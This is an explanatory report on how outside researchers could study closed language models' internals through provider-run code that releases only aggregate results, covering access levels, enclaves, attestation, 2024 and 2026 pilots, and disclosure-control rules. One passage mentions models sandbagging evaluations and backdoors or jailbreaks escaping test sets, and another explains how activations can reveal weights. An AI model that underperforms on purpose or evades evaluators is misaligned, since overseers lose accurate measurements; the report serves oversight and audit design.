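# Interpretability research on closed models when only summary statistics may leave the provider's machines

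## What does it mean to study a model's internals and receive only aggregates?

Interpretability research studies how an AI model gets from an input to an output by examining the numbers the model computes along the way. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can run it on their own machines and inspect all of these numbers. Many of the most capable models are closed, which means the company that built the model keeps its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it computes, on its own servers. People outside the company can send the model text and read its reply, but they can't see what it computes in between.

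One way around this is for an outside researcher to write an analysis as code and send it to the provider, the company or institute that holds the weights. The provider runs the code with the model on its own hardware, a practice called remote execution. The code can use the model's internal numbers while it runs, but the researcher receives only aggregates, which are single numbers or short lists of numbers computed over many inputs, such as a mean, a count or an accuracy. The provider's output rule defines which results may leave, and in an output check a person or a program compares each result with that rule before releasing it.

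### Activations and the methods that use them

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. An activation is the vector that a layer computes at one token of one input. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next.

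In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes a change to the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. The running total for each token, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream, and the number of entries in the vector is the model's width. The changes come from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, which is why many analyses take their measurements there.

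Four methods account for much of the research on activations. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true or which language it is in. They then count how often the probe is right on examples it wasn't trained on. A high score indicates that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can pick up.

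Activation patching intervenes in the model as it runs. The code runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers usually scale this patching effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch fully restored the original answer. Ablation, a simpler method, sets part of the model to zero or to its average value and checks what the model can no longer do.

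A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to. To test the claim, they typically switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still does the task.

A single number inside an activation rarely means anything recognisable, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder or the related transcoder, to approximate activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a sparse feature, which is active on few tokens. Those tokens often have something in common, such as legal language. A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active.

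### Between black-box and full access

Discussions of outside access usually sort it by depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and see its outputs, including its written chain of thought and the outputs of versions without safety training. AL2, or grey-box access, adds the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, control over how it samples them, and fine-tuning, meaning further training on the evaluator's own data. AL3, or white-box access, adds full access to activations and gradients. (A gradient states how a small change in each internal number would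 change a chosen measure of the output.)

Activations do not fit neatly into this scheme. Charnock and colleagues' overview of access types lists viewing inner activations under grey-box access, but their specification of AL2 leaves it out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, restates the same three levels and puts partial access to selected activations at AL2. The disagreement is understandable, since neither scheme distinguishes what the evaluator's code may read from what the evaluator may read. When the code runs remotely under an output rule, it has something like AL3 access, but the evaluator receives only a few figures.

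The nearest existing term is "de facto white-box" access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines as the ability to run arbitrary processes on a system indirectly, on the condition that nobody can copy its parameters (weights). The paper counts mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, as possible with this access, along with fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks. But the condition protects only the parameters, so an outsider could satisfy it and still export every activation. An aggregates-only rule also keeps the activations on the provider's machines, so the paper's conclusion about interpretability does not carry over without further argument.

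| Form of access | What the researcher's code can use | What the researcher can read |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (AL1) | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs |
| Grey-box (AL2) | The same, plus token probabilities and fine-tuning | The same as the code |
| Aggregates only | Activations, and gradients if the provider allows them | Results that the output rule permits |
| De facto white-box | The whole system, in place | Anything short of a copy of the parameters |
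| White-box (AL3) | Activations, gradients and unnormalised token scores | The same as the code |

On the public record that Charnock and colleagues surveyed in January 2026, no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

### Input to code, output to a person

Nearly every analysis of a model's internals requires code to process raw activations, but far fewer require a person to see them. Bucknall and Trager note in passing, in their catalogue of access types, that training a probe may not require the researcher to view the values it trains on, and that an ablation can be informative even if nobody knows what the ablated part contained.

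Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a closed model's fortieth layer carries information about the truth of a statement. The code feeds 2,000 labelled statements to the model, keeps the activation at the last token of each, fits a probe on 1,500 of the activations and tests it on the other 500. These steps all handle data about individual statements. The last step divides the number of correct answers by 500, and the researcher would have reported that fraction in the results table anyway. Similarly, patching code has to copy a vector from one run to another, but nobody needs to read the vector.

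The difference in scale is large. Take one layer of width 8,192, a text of one million tokens (some ten novels) and two bytes for each number:

8,192 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16,384,000,000 bytes, or about 16.4 GB.

An accuracy figure fits in eight bytes, so the raw activations from one layer are about two billion times larger than the result. For a model with eighty such layers, the raw activations would come to 1.3 terabytes, and the result might be eighty accuracies. A small result is not necessarily an aggregate, though. An accuracy computed on a single statement also fits in eight bytes, but it reveals how the probe did on that statement.

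Researchers sometimes need to look at single cases. They usually look at scores computed from the activation vectors, such as a probe's score on a particular statement or how strongly a feature fired on a particular word, and seldom at the vectors themselves. The term "raw per-example activations" covers both the activations and the scores derived from them, kept separately for each input or token.

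An analysis can still be done if the researcher can reach its conclusion from permitted aggregates, without anyone outside the provider reading raw per-example activations. A job can run without error and return exactly the numbers requested, yet still not support the researcher's conclusion. For instance, a job might show that a certain sparse feature fires on 0.02 percent of tokens. That figure is enough to establish how rare the feature is, but it is of little help in showing that the feature represents legal language, because people usually find out what a feature represents by reading passages on which it fires.

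### Where the idea came from

The general principle is older than its use on language models. In a 2020 paper on "structured transparency", Trask and colleagues called a system structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) quotes their definition and gives the archetypal example of a sniffer dog, which signals whether a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about its contents. An aggregate from a closed model ought likewise to answer the researcher's question and reveal nothing else about the model.

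Shevlane describes a file of weights as both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without owning a copy. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it. Most of the chapter deals with ordinary users, but a short passage discusses researchers who want to study a model's safety. Developers could give trusted researchers deeper access in return for a promise of secrecy, or they could use the arrangement described above, in which the researcher uploads a tool that automates the interpretability analysis and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results. Shevlane leaves open how deep such an analysis could go before it gave away too much, and asks whether researchers might study specific neurons or only the higher-level workings of whole layers. The proposal also does not specify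 what "the results" may contain, which an output rule has to settle.

A year later Bucknall and Trager asked what access researchers need. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety, 25 of them on interpretability. Fourteen of the interpretability papers studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine studied open-source models and two used a mixture. None relied on a commercial interface alone. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed twelve researchers, one of whom said of interpretability work that "you'd need everything", including full code access to the model.

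Interviewees gave different answers when asked whether researchers could experiment on internals without learning the exact values. One thought it feasible for representations that the field already understands well, and named causal tracing, a form of activation patching, as a way to map what happens where in a model "without actually knowing exactly what the numbers are". Another objected that any such scheme would reveal a good deal about the architecture, such as the number and size of its attention and MLP layers. These answers are compatible, because the first was about whether the research would work and the second was about what would leak. For example, a table with one average patching effect for every attention head contains nothing about any single input, but its number of rows reveals how many heads the model has.

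Twelve interviews are limited evidence, and the paper collection stops in April 2023, before sparse features became a common tool. The research interface that Bucknall and Trager later recommended also did not include access to activations among its core features. They asked for better information about models, token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models, and suggested that access to internals might become necessary if interpretability matured. But they did point to a proposal by OpenMined, an organisation that builds software for privacy-preserving data analysis, under which auditors would write their code against mock pieces of a system and then have it run remotely on the real one. For interpretability, the natural mock is an open-weight model, on which researchers can test their code before sending it to the provider.

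### Why providers hold back

A provider worries first about the weights, since whoever has them has the model. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Remote execution prevents this kind of leak because researchers never receive the weights.

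Activations should also stay on the provider's machines, because they can reveal the weights. Many steps inside a layer multiply an incoming vector by a matrix of weights. Anyone who has the vectors from just before and just after such a step, for enough tokens, can solve for the matrix. If the incoming vectors have width 8,192, this takes 8,192 linearly independent ones. A million tokens provide more than a hundred times that many vectors, and the extra ones help average out rounding errors. The residual stream at a single layer does not include both the input and the output of such a step, so some exports of activations are far more dangerous than others. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered internal parameters or embedding layers (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), and they warn that even token probabilities can reveal a model's width.

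Trade secrets also include information other than weights, such as architecture. Bucknall and Trager add that even a fact such as a model's size can spur other companies to build a model as large.

Hurel and colleagues graded these dangers using three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all. They rate read access to model internals as a high risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and a medium risk for someone reconstructing a model's capabilities from knowledge of its design. Their technical controls against theft include "no-export environments", which are close to what an aggregates-only rule creates. They describe the ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, itself a provider, supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues state that the views are not necessarily Google's.

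They put modifying activations, which includes patching, in the same category as modifying weights and safety controls, the highest-risk category in their scheme. This seems too severe for research jobs. A patch changes one run of the model and leaves the weights as they were, whereas fine-tuning or a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) persists. Still, an output rule governs only what leaves the provider's machines, so the provider also has to isolate the job to protect against code that tampers with the model during a run.

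### Why outsiders ask for more than outputs

One reason to study a model's internals is that tests of its behaviour can miss faults. Casper and colleagues argue that no set of queries can cover the space of possible inputs, so the findings depend on which inputs the evaluators think of. Jailbreaks and backdoors in particular tend to escape ordinary test sets. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the faulty internal reasoning. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may sandbag, or perform below its real ability during an evaluation, and suggest that probes on activations may help to detect this. However, the successes of white-box methods that they cite come from open models, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that the methods would work as well on closed ones.

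Academic researchers have a plainer motive. Some of the things they want to study did not exist in the models they could open up. Seven of the twelve people whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that a lack of access often decided whether a project went ahead. One described variable binding, the ability to keep track of what x and y stand for after a user has defined them. GPT-4 did this with little trouble but the open models of the time struggled, so the researcher doubted that the open models' mechanisms were worth working out. Open-weight models have since come much closer to closed ones, which weakens this argument somewhat, but it still applies fully to questions about a particular product. If a company says that its model does not recognise when it is being tested, researchers cannot settle whether that is true by studying another company's model.

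For that kind of question the outsider also wants independence, which the aggregates-only arrangement provides only in part. The researcher chooses the question and writes the code, which is much better than reading the provider's account of its own measurements. But the provider runs the code, so the researcher has to trust the provider that the number came from the right model, unless the result is backed by a technical safeguard such as a secure enclave (a sealed computing environment that provides evidence of what ran inside it).

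## How does a job run, and who decides what leaves?

The probe job described earlier, which reads one layer's activations on 2,000 true or false statements and returns one accuracy score, goes through six steps: an agreed interface, submission, code review, execution, an output check and release. The closest precedents are two pilot evaluations that used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code on data its author can't see. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial in 2024, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one on a commercial model. In both pilots, the two sides approved the code in advance and the result then went straight to the agreed recipient. When only summary statistics may leave, the output must also be checked before release, because reviewers can't always tell from the code what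 it will return.

### From interface to release

The provider first publishes an interface that lists what researchers' code may call. It often comes with a mock model that behaves like the real one but has made-up contents. The provider can refuse access to parts of the model by leaving them out of the interface. An interface for interpretability research reveals a lot about the model, since code that reads the fortieth layer has to name it. In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This did no harm because the model was public, but the team listed hiding the architecture as future work.

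Next, the researcher submits the code with policies on what goes in, what comes out and when the code may run. For the probe job, these might allow the labelled statements as input, one accuracy figure as output and a single run. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to hide their test data, and sometimes their methods, because a provider that sees the questions may end up training on them. PySyft therefore lets the provider review the code without seeing the researcher's data.

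During code review, the provider's staff can reject the code or ask for changes. PySyft requires approval from both sides, so the researcher can also refuse if the provider's own code looks like it might copy the test data. But an aggregates-only rule is harder to enforce when the reviewer can't see the data. Suppose the probe code reports one accuracy per topic, and the topic labels are in the private dataset. A reviewer who reads only the code can't tell whether a topic has 200 statements or only one, in which case its accuracy would not be an aggregate.

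The provider's machines then run the job next to the model. The provider can stop it at any point, and the researcher should see little more than whether the job is running, finished or failed. Error messages also need limits, because a crashing program can print the values it was working on.

The output check is the provider's last chance to refuse. The provider can also catch a topic with only one statement at this stage, if the code reports group sizes along with the accuracies. The researcher sees nothing until the result passes. The system then sends the result to the recipients named at submission, who can be one party or both in the 2026 design. In the 2024 pilot, the system also shut down and erased whatever was left.

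### NNsight and NDIF

The researcher's code also needs access to the internals of a running model, which the open-source Python library NNsight provides. Its companion, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), is an academic service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on a shared cluster and runs researchers' experiments on them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together.

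A researcher writes ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. Before running the code, NNsight records its operations as an intervention graph, a data structure that lists each operation and where its inputs come from. Links called getters bring values from the model, such as the output of layer 40, into the researcher's calculation. Links called setters put values back into the model, as activation patching requires. The combined graph of the model and the interventions can't contain loops, so code can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run.

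NNsight sends this graph to the NDIF server, which inserts the researcher's operations into the model's computation and runs the two together. The researcher calls `.save()` on the values to return, and everything else stays on the server.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the library with an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. That MLP has 14,336 neurons (individual entries in its internal vector). If a researcher runs 1,000 prompts of five tokens each, here are three things they could save:

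| Value marked with `.save()` | Numbers returned | Aggregate? |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron at every token | 71,680,000 | No |
| Neuron 394 at the last token of the first prompt | 1 | No |
| Neuron 394 at the last token, averaged over all prompts | 1 | Yes |

NNsight handles all three requests the same way. NDIF blocks direct access to the model's parameters and accepts only whitelisted operations, but these limits are meant to keep users' experiments from interfering with each other. They don't restrict how much a user can save. A provider that wanted to release only aggregates would have to add that rule itself.

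The graph would make the rule easier to enforce. It shows which values the researcher has marked and the operations that produce them, and PyTorch can work out the size of each value before the model runs. A provider could use this to reject the first request in the table automatically. Size alone can't distinguish the other two, so a checker would also have to trace the saved number back and confirm that many prompts went into it. These checks would be much harder with unrestricted code. The 2024 PySyft pilot allowed researchers to import any Python package, and Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for studying its models, also runs arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that Garçon must therefore give each user a separate copy of the model.

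Researchers already have a practical reason to return small results. Petals, an older system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer and back for each intervention. NDIF can calculate a patching effect on the server and return only that, and it was much faster than Petals in a test over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. At that speed, the 16.4 GB of activations from the earlier example would take about four and a half minutes to download.

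NDIF hosts no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage companies to do so.

### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave can reduce how much a researcher has to trust the provider. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts with a temporary key, created when the enclave starts and destroyed when it stops. Even someone who controls the machine can't read the data inside. According to Anthropic's design document on confidential inference, the hardware also disables debugging features, so nobody can pause the program and inspect or alter what it is doing.

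Attestation provides evidence of what software the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs a statement containing these fingerprints, using a key derived from a secret the manufacturer built into it. The researcher sends data only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the statement is fresh and that the fingerprints match the software both sides agreed on. The source code should be public, because the fingerprints mean little unless anyone can rebuild the software and get the same ones.

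Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend this to results. In their protocol, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to one aggregated result, then publishes it in a public log. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne worry that a provider might submit one version of a model for evaluation and sell another. The hash identifies the tested version without describing it, but doesn't show which model customers are using, so Schnabl and colleagues also run the public service in an enclave, where users can check that the hash matches. Their prototype ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, the specialised chip that normally runs large models, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU.

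Attestation proves only which software ran. If both sides approve a program that returns every activation, the enclave will sign that output just as it would sign a single mean. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) accordingly treats output privacy, or what a result reveals about its inputs, separately from verification. Schnabl and colleagues' single result is an aggregate only because the agreed audit code computes one.

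This setup still requires some trust in the chip's manufacturer, because the guarantees would fail if its keys leaked or if it cooperated with the machine's owner. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that communication between many GPUs could leak details of a model in the same way.

For a job that releases only summary statistics, the enclave would mostly benefit the researcher, since the weights stay on the provider's machines anyway. It would provide evidence that the agreed job ran and keep the researcher's test data secret.

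### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested whether two organisations could approve and run such a job together. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for UK AISI's confidential data. The job ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

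By the team's own timing, preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent waiting for the computers to transfer the files, run the job and deliver the result, which suggests that the human steps took up most of the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run. The evaluation used only five rows of data and a tiny model, so it provides little evidence of how long a reviewer would need for real research code.

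Two years later, Google DeepMind ran a version with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The tests ran in an enclave on Google's cloud that combined an H100 with memory encryption from Intel. AVERI used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main purpose was to keep test questions from leaking into a model's training.

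Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and the party that launched the enclave had no special power except to switch it off. Companies often don't want to show all of their code, so the design lets them hide parts if a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. But Gemini's software depended on Google's proprietary versions of some operations, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or have the tool check it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intended.

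An interpretability researcher would face a similar problem. If the hidden code altered the activations before passing them to the probe, the attestation would show that the same hidden code had run, and the researcher couldn't detect the change from the probe's accuracy.

Accounts of what left the enclave differ. Trask, Messing and colleagues' diagram of the general design shows the evaluator receiving "aggregate metrics". But their description of the experiment says that AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff evaluated them, which they could not have done with aggregates alone. That description is the better guide to what happened, so AVERI must have received the model's individual responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. According to MINT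 Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the public received only an account of the method, not a score.

Google revealed little by releasing individual responses, because anyone who uses Gemini can already read its responses. Releasing individual activations would reveal information that users can't already get. Both pilots tested a model's behaviour, so nobody had to decide which measurements of its internals were safe to release.

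### Attempts at interpretability in an enclave

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented. There are two notable efforts to close this gap for research on model internals, a design and a working test.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes "glass-box" access with three parts. An enclave runs the model, a standard interface gives the evaluator's code analytical signals from inside the model, and a "governed egress" pipeline controls what leaves, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. This is close to the arrangement considered here, but limiting extraction doesn't necessarily mean releasing only summary statistics. A pipeline could release a few raw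 activations and still keep the risk of copying the model low. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, while the interface for reading internals still has to be built and tested.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a similar test using vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability library from UK AISI, on GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters, but its weights are open, so the test did not involve a closed model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that confidential computing adds 33 to 38 percent to running time. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service Pour Demain used, and Tinfoil (2026) later described the measurements as joint work with Pour Demain. Because these are a vendor's figures, an independent measurement would be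 useful.

Most of the extra time comes from the connection between the computer's main processor and its GPUs. Confidential mode encrypts the data that crosses this connection, so each crossing takes longer. Normally vLLM, the program that runs the model, records the hundreds of GPU instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with one command. But vllm-lens copies activations out with small pieces of Python code that a replay would skip, so it turns the recording off, and the main processor has to send the instructions one at a time.

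McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the effects by timing three setups:

| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM without recording, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

They list GLM-5.1's figures separately, 6.7 percent for the first setup and 33.4 percent for the third, so the times in the table and the upper figure of 38 percent seem to come from another model. In either case, the library adds only a few percentage points to the overhead of confidential mode.

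The percentages understate the slowdown a researcher would notice. Even in ordinary mode, turning the recording off makes the job about three and a half times slower. A job with vllm-lens in an enclave takes almost five times as long as ordinary use of the model outside one (2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9), and most of that slowdown would remain without the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording on for all layers except those the researcher wants to read. Phala, another confidential-computing vendor, also finds that frequent small transfers cause much of the delay and that software changes can reduce it.

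The library also limits which analyses are possible. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the post that introduced it, it works only with the residual stream for now, though users can add other access points. The residual stream is enough for many probes, but a study of individual attention heads would need an extension or another tool, such as NNsight.

Pour Demain's system includes controls that restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say which results those controls let out, so the test is better evidence that interpretability code can run in an enclave than that an aggregates-only rule would work.

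## What counts as an aggregate?

A provider that promises to release "only aggregates" could mean that every number it releases summarises many inputs, or that it releases only a few numbers. People easily confuse the two because the most familiar results meet both conditions. The probe accuracy in the earlier example is a single number that summarises 500 test statements.

Other results meet only one condition. Suppose the code averages layer 40's activations over a million tokens. No single token has much effect on the average, but each activation has 8,192 entries, so the average has 8,192 entries too. A covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together, is much bigger. Counting each pair once and adding each entry's own variance gives

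8,192 × 8,193 ÷ 2 = 33,558,528 numbers,

or about 67 megabytes at two bytes each. All 33.6 million are averages over the same million tokens. By contrast, a one-sentence description of what a single activation represents takes up perhaps a hundred bytes, and it isn't an average of anything.

An output rule therefore needs two limits, one on how few inputs a number may summarise and one on how many numbers may leave.

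### Sorting the usual outputs

This section compares three possible output rules, all of which require each number to summarise many inputs. The strict rule also caps a result at 100 numbers and bars the names of individual layers, attention heads and neurons. The moderate rule allows those names and up to 1,000 numbers. The loose rule has no cap. These caps are illustrative, but any moderate cap between 800 and 8,000 would allow the same outputs below. The table assumes a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

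| Output | How many numbers | Summarises many inputs? | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 1 | Yes | Release | Release | Release |
| Histogram of probe scores | 20 bars | Yes, if every bar counts many inputs | Release | Release | Release |
| Grid of average patching effects, layer by token position | 80 × 10 = 800 | Yes | Refuse | Release | Release |
| Edge list (the connections in a circuit, with average scores) | 300, plus component names | Yes | Refuse | Release | Release |
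| Mean activation | 8,192 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Release |
| Probe weights | 8,193 | Yes, through fitting | Refuse | Refuse | Release |
| Covariance matrix | 33.6 million | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Release |
| Top-example list for a sparse feature | 20 passages with scores | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Written explanation of one activation | One sentence | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

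The histogram can be released only if each bar counts enough inputs. The outermost bars often count only one or two, which would reveal the highest and lowest scores almost exactly. The code can merge these smaller bars with their neighbours before release.

Researchers can sometimes reduce a result to fit the strict rule. For example, averaging the patching grid over the early, middle and late thirds of the model leaves 30 numbers and no layer names. An edge list is harder to reduce because it shows which components feed which others, and without the component names it no longer describes a circuit.

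The mean activation, the probe weights and the covariance matrix are all in the model's internal coordinates, so researchers can use them for further analysis on their own machines. For example, someone who has the mean activation for true statements, the mean for false ones and the covariance matrix can build a new probe without sending the provider another job. A provider might refuse to release them for this reason. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes health-research software that relies on the same property. Each institution returns summaries that often contain everything a regression needs, so the combined result is usually mathematically identical to one from the pooled patient records.

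All three rules would block the last two outputs in the table. A top-example list shows the passages where a feature fires most strongly. The researcher may have supplied those passages, but the ranking comes from per-example scores. Both outputs are short, so a provider that limited only the size of results would let them through.

### How health research and official statistics do it

For many years, statistical offices and health services have run approved code on records that researchers can't see, and they have detailed rules on what may leave. Many follow a framework called the Five Safes, which Avraam and colleagues give as five questions. Is this use of the data appropriate? Can the users be trusted? Does the facility limit unauthorised use? Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? Are the results non-disclosive, meaning that nobody could work out confidential information from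 them? An output rule addresses only the last question, and it must be stricter if the other safeguards are weak.

Three systems automate the checking of results to different degrees. DataSHIELD, described by Avraam and colleagues, automates nearly all of it. Researchers can call only approved functions, some of which create objects that stay on the server, while others return summaries after passing a check. There is no equivalent of a print command, and regressions don't return fitted values or residuals (the predictions and errors for individual people). Avraam and colleagues still recommend that a person check results before publication. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing NHS patient records in England, researchers are expected to apply the platform's rules themselves, and a team then reviews what they want to release. SACRO is in between. It tests each table or regression as the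 researcher produces it and gives human checkers a report (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022, *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*). A "pass" means only that the result has met a minimum standard.

The most common rule sets a minimum number of people behind each statistic, because the average of one person's income is that person's income. DataSHIELD's *Disclosure control* calls five the most common threshold worldwide and notes that many census providers are moving to ten. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the guidance of a British service for linked population studies, already uses ten. A pilot that lets British and American cancer registries study rare childhood tumours together hides results below five, according to Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025).

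AI companies use such rules too, though for their users' data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a language model sorted about 1.1 million messages into categories so that no researcher had to read them. The team also compared usage across occupations and education levels in a "data clean room", a system that returns only combined figures. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the clean room's minimum group size was 100 users.

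| System or project | Smallest group it reports | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| DataSHIELD (default) | 3 | A regression may have at most 0.33 parameters per record; a list of categories may have at most 40 entries |
| UK–US cancer pilot | 5 | Random noise on each combined figure |
| OpenSAFELY | 8 | Counts rounded to the nearest 5 |
| SACRO (default) | 10 | No minimum or maximum values for subgroups; limits on dominant contributors |
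| UK LLC | 10 | |
| ChatGPT study | 100 | |

Two sensible rules for protecting small counts can interfere with each other. OpenSAFELY used to require researchers to remove counts of five or fewer. If they also rounded the remaining counts to the nearest five, a published "5" could only mean six or seven, because eight rounds to ten. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) therefore raised the threshold to seven or fewer and made rounding compulsory.

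A minimum count doesn't help much if one member accounts for nearly all of the total. Suppose a neuron's value is 500 on one input and 0.1 on each of 99 others. The mean is 5.099, and multiplying it by 100 gives 509.9, which is within two percent of the largest value. Dominance rules catch cases like this. By default, SACRO requires the two largest contributions to make up less than 90 percent of the total, and here they make up 98 percent. It also applies a "p% rule", which requires all contributions except the three largest to add up to at least 10 percent of the largest one. Here they add up to 9.7, below the required 50.

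Checkers also have to compare results with one another. In an example from OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, one table shows eight people aged 21 to 30 with heart disease and another shows that seven men in that age group have it, so one woman in the group must have it too. Statisticians call this differencing. SACRO checks each result as the researcher produces it, so it doesn't check for differencing across tables. The Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), written for users of health data in Northern Ireland, requires researchers to check for it themselves.

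Some services treat all these numbers as fixed limits, while others treat them as starting points. Preen and colleagues favour the second approach because a fixed rule can't account for context. A zero in a table might reveal that nobody in a region earns above a certain amount, or it might only show that people born without an organ don't get cancer of that organ. Their approach lets a researcher ask for an exception by showing that the result is safe, important and unusual. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, also allows different solutions for different datasets. This flexibility depends on checkers who understand the risks, and hardly anyone has checked measurements of a closed model's internals.

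### What changes when the secret is the model

The rules above protect a person's record. Each patient contributes a small part of a mean, so the mean reveals less about any one of them as the group grows. But every input to a language model passes through the same model, so averaging over more inputs hides the individual inputs but not the model. A larger sample can even expose the model more, because it gives a more precise estimate of whatever the researcher is measuring.

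Health researchers can publish findings about a population while keeping facts about each person secret. In interpretability research, the findings are facts about the model, which may be the very thing the provider wants to keep secret. The provider therefore has to decide which of these facts it is willing to reveal, and it can't do that by setting a minimum count.

Adding noise has the same problem. The cancer pilot uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to make results nearly the same with or without any one patient. At its setting of ε = 1, one patient's presence can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Applied to a probe, this method would hide whether a particular statement was in the test set, but hiding the model would take enough noise to obscure the finding too.

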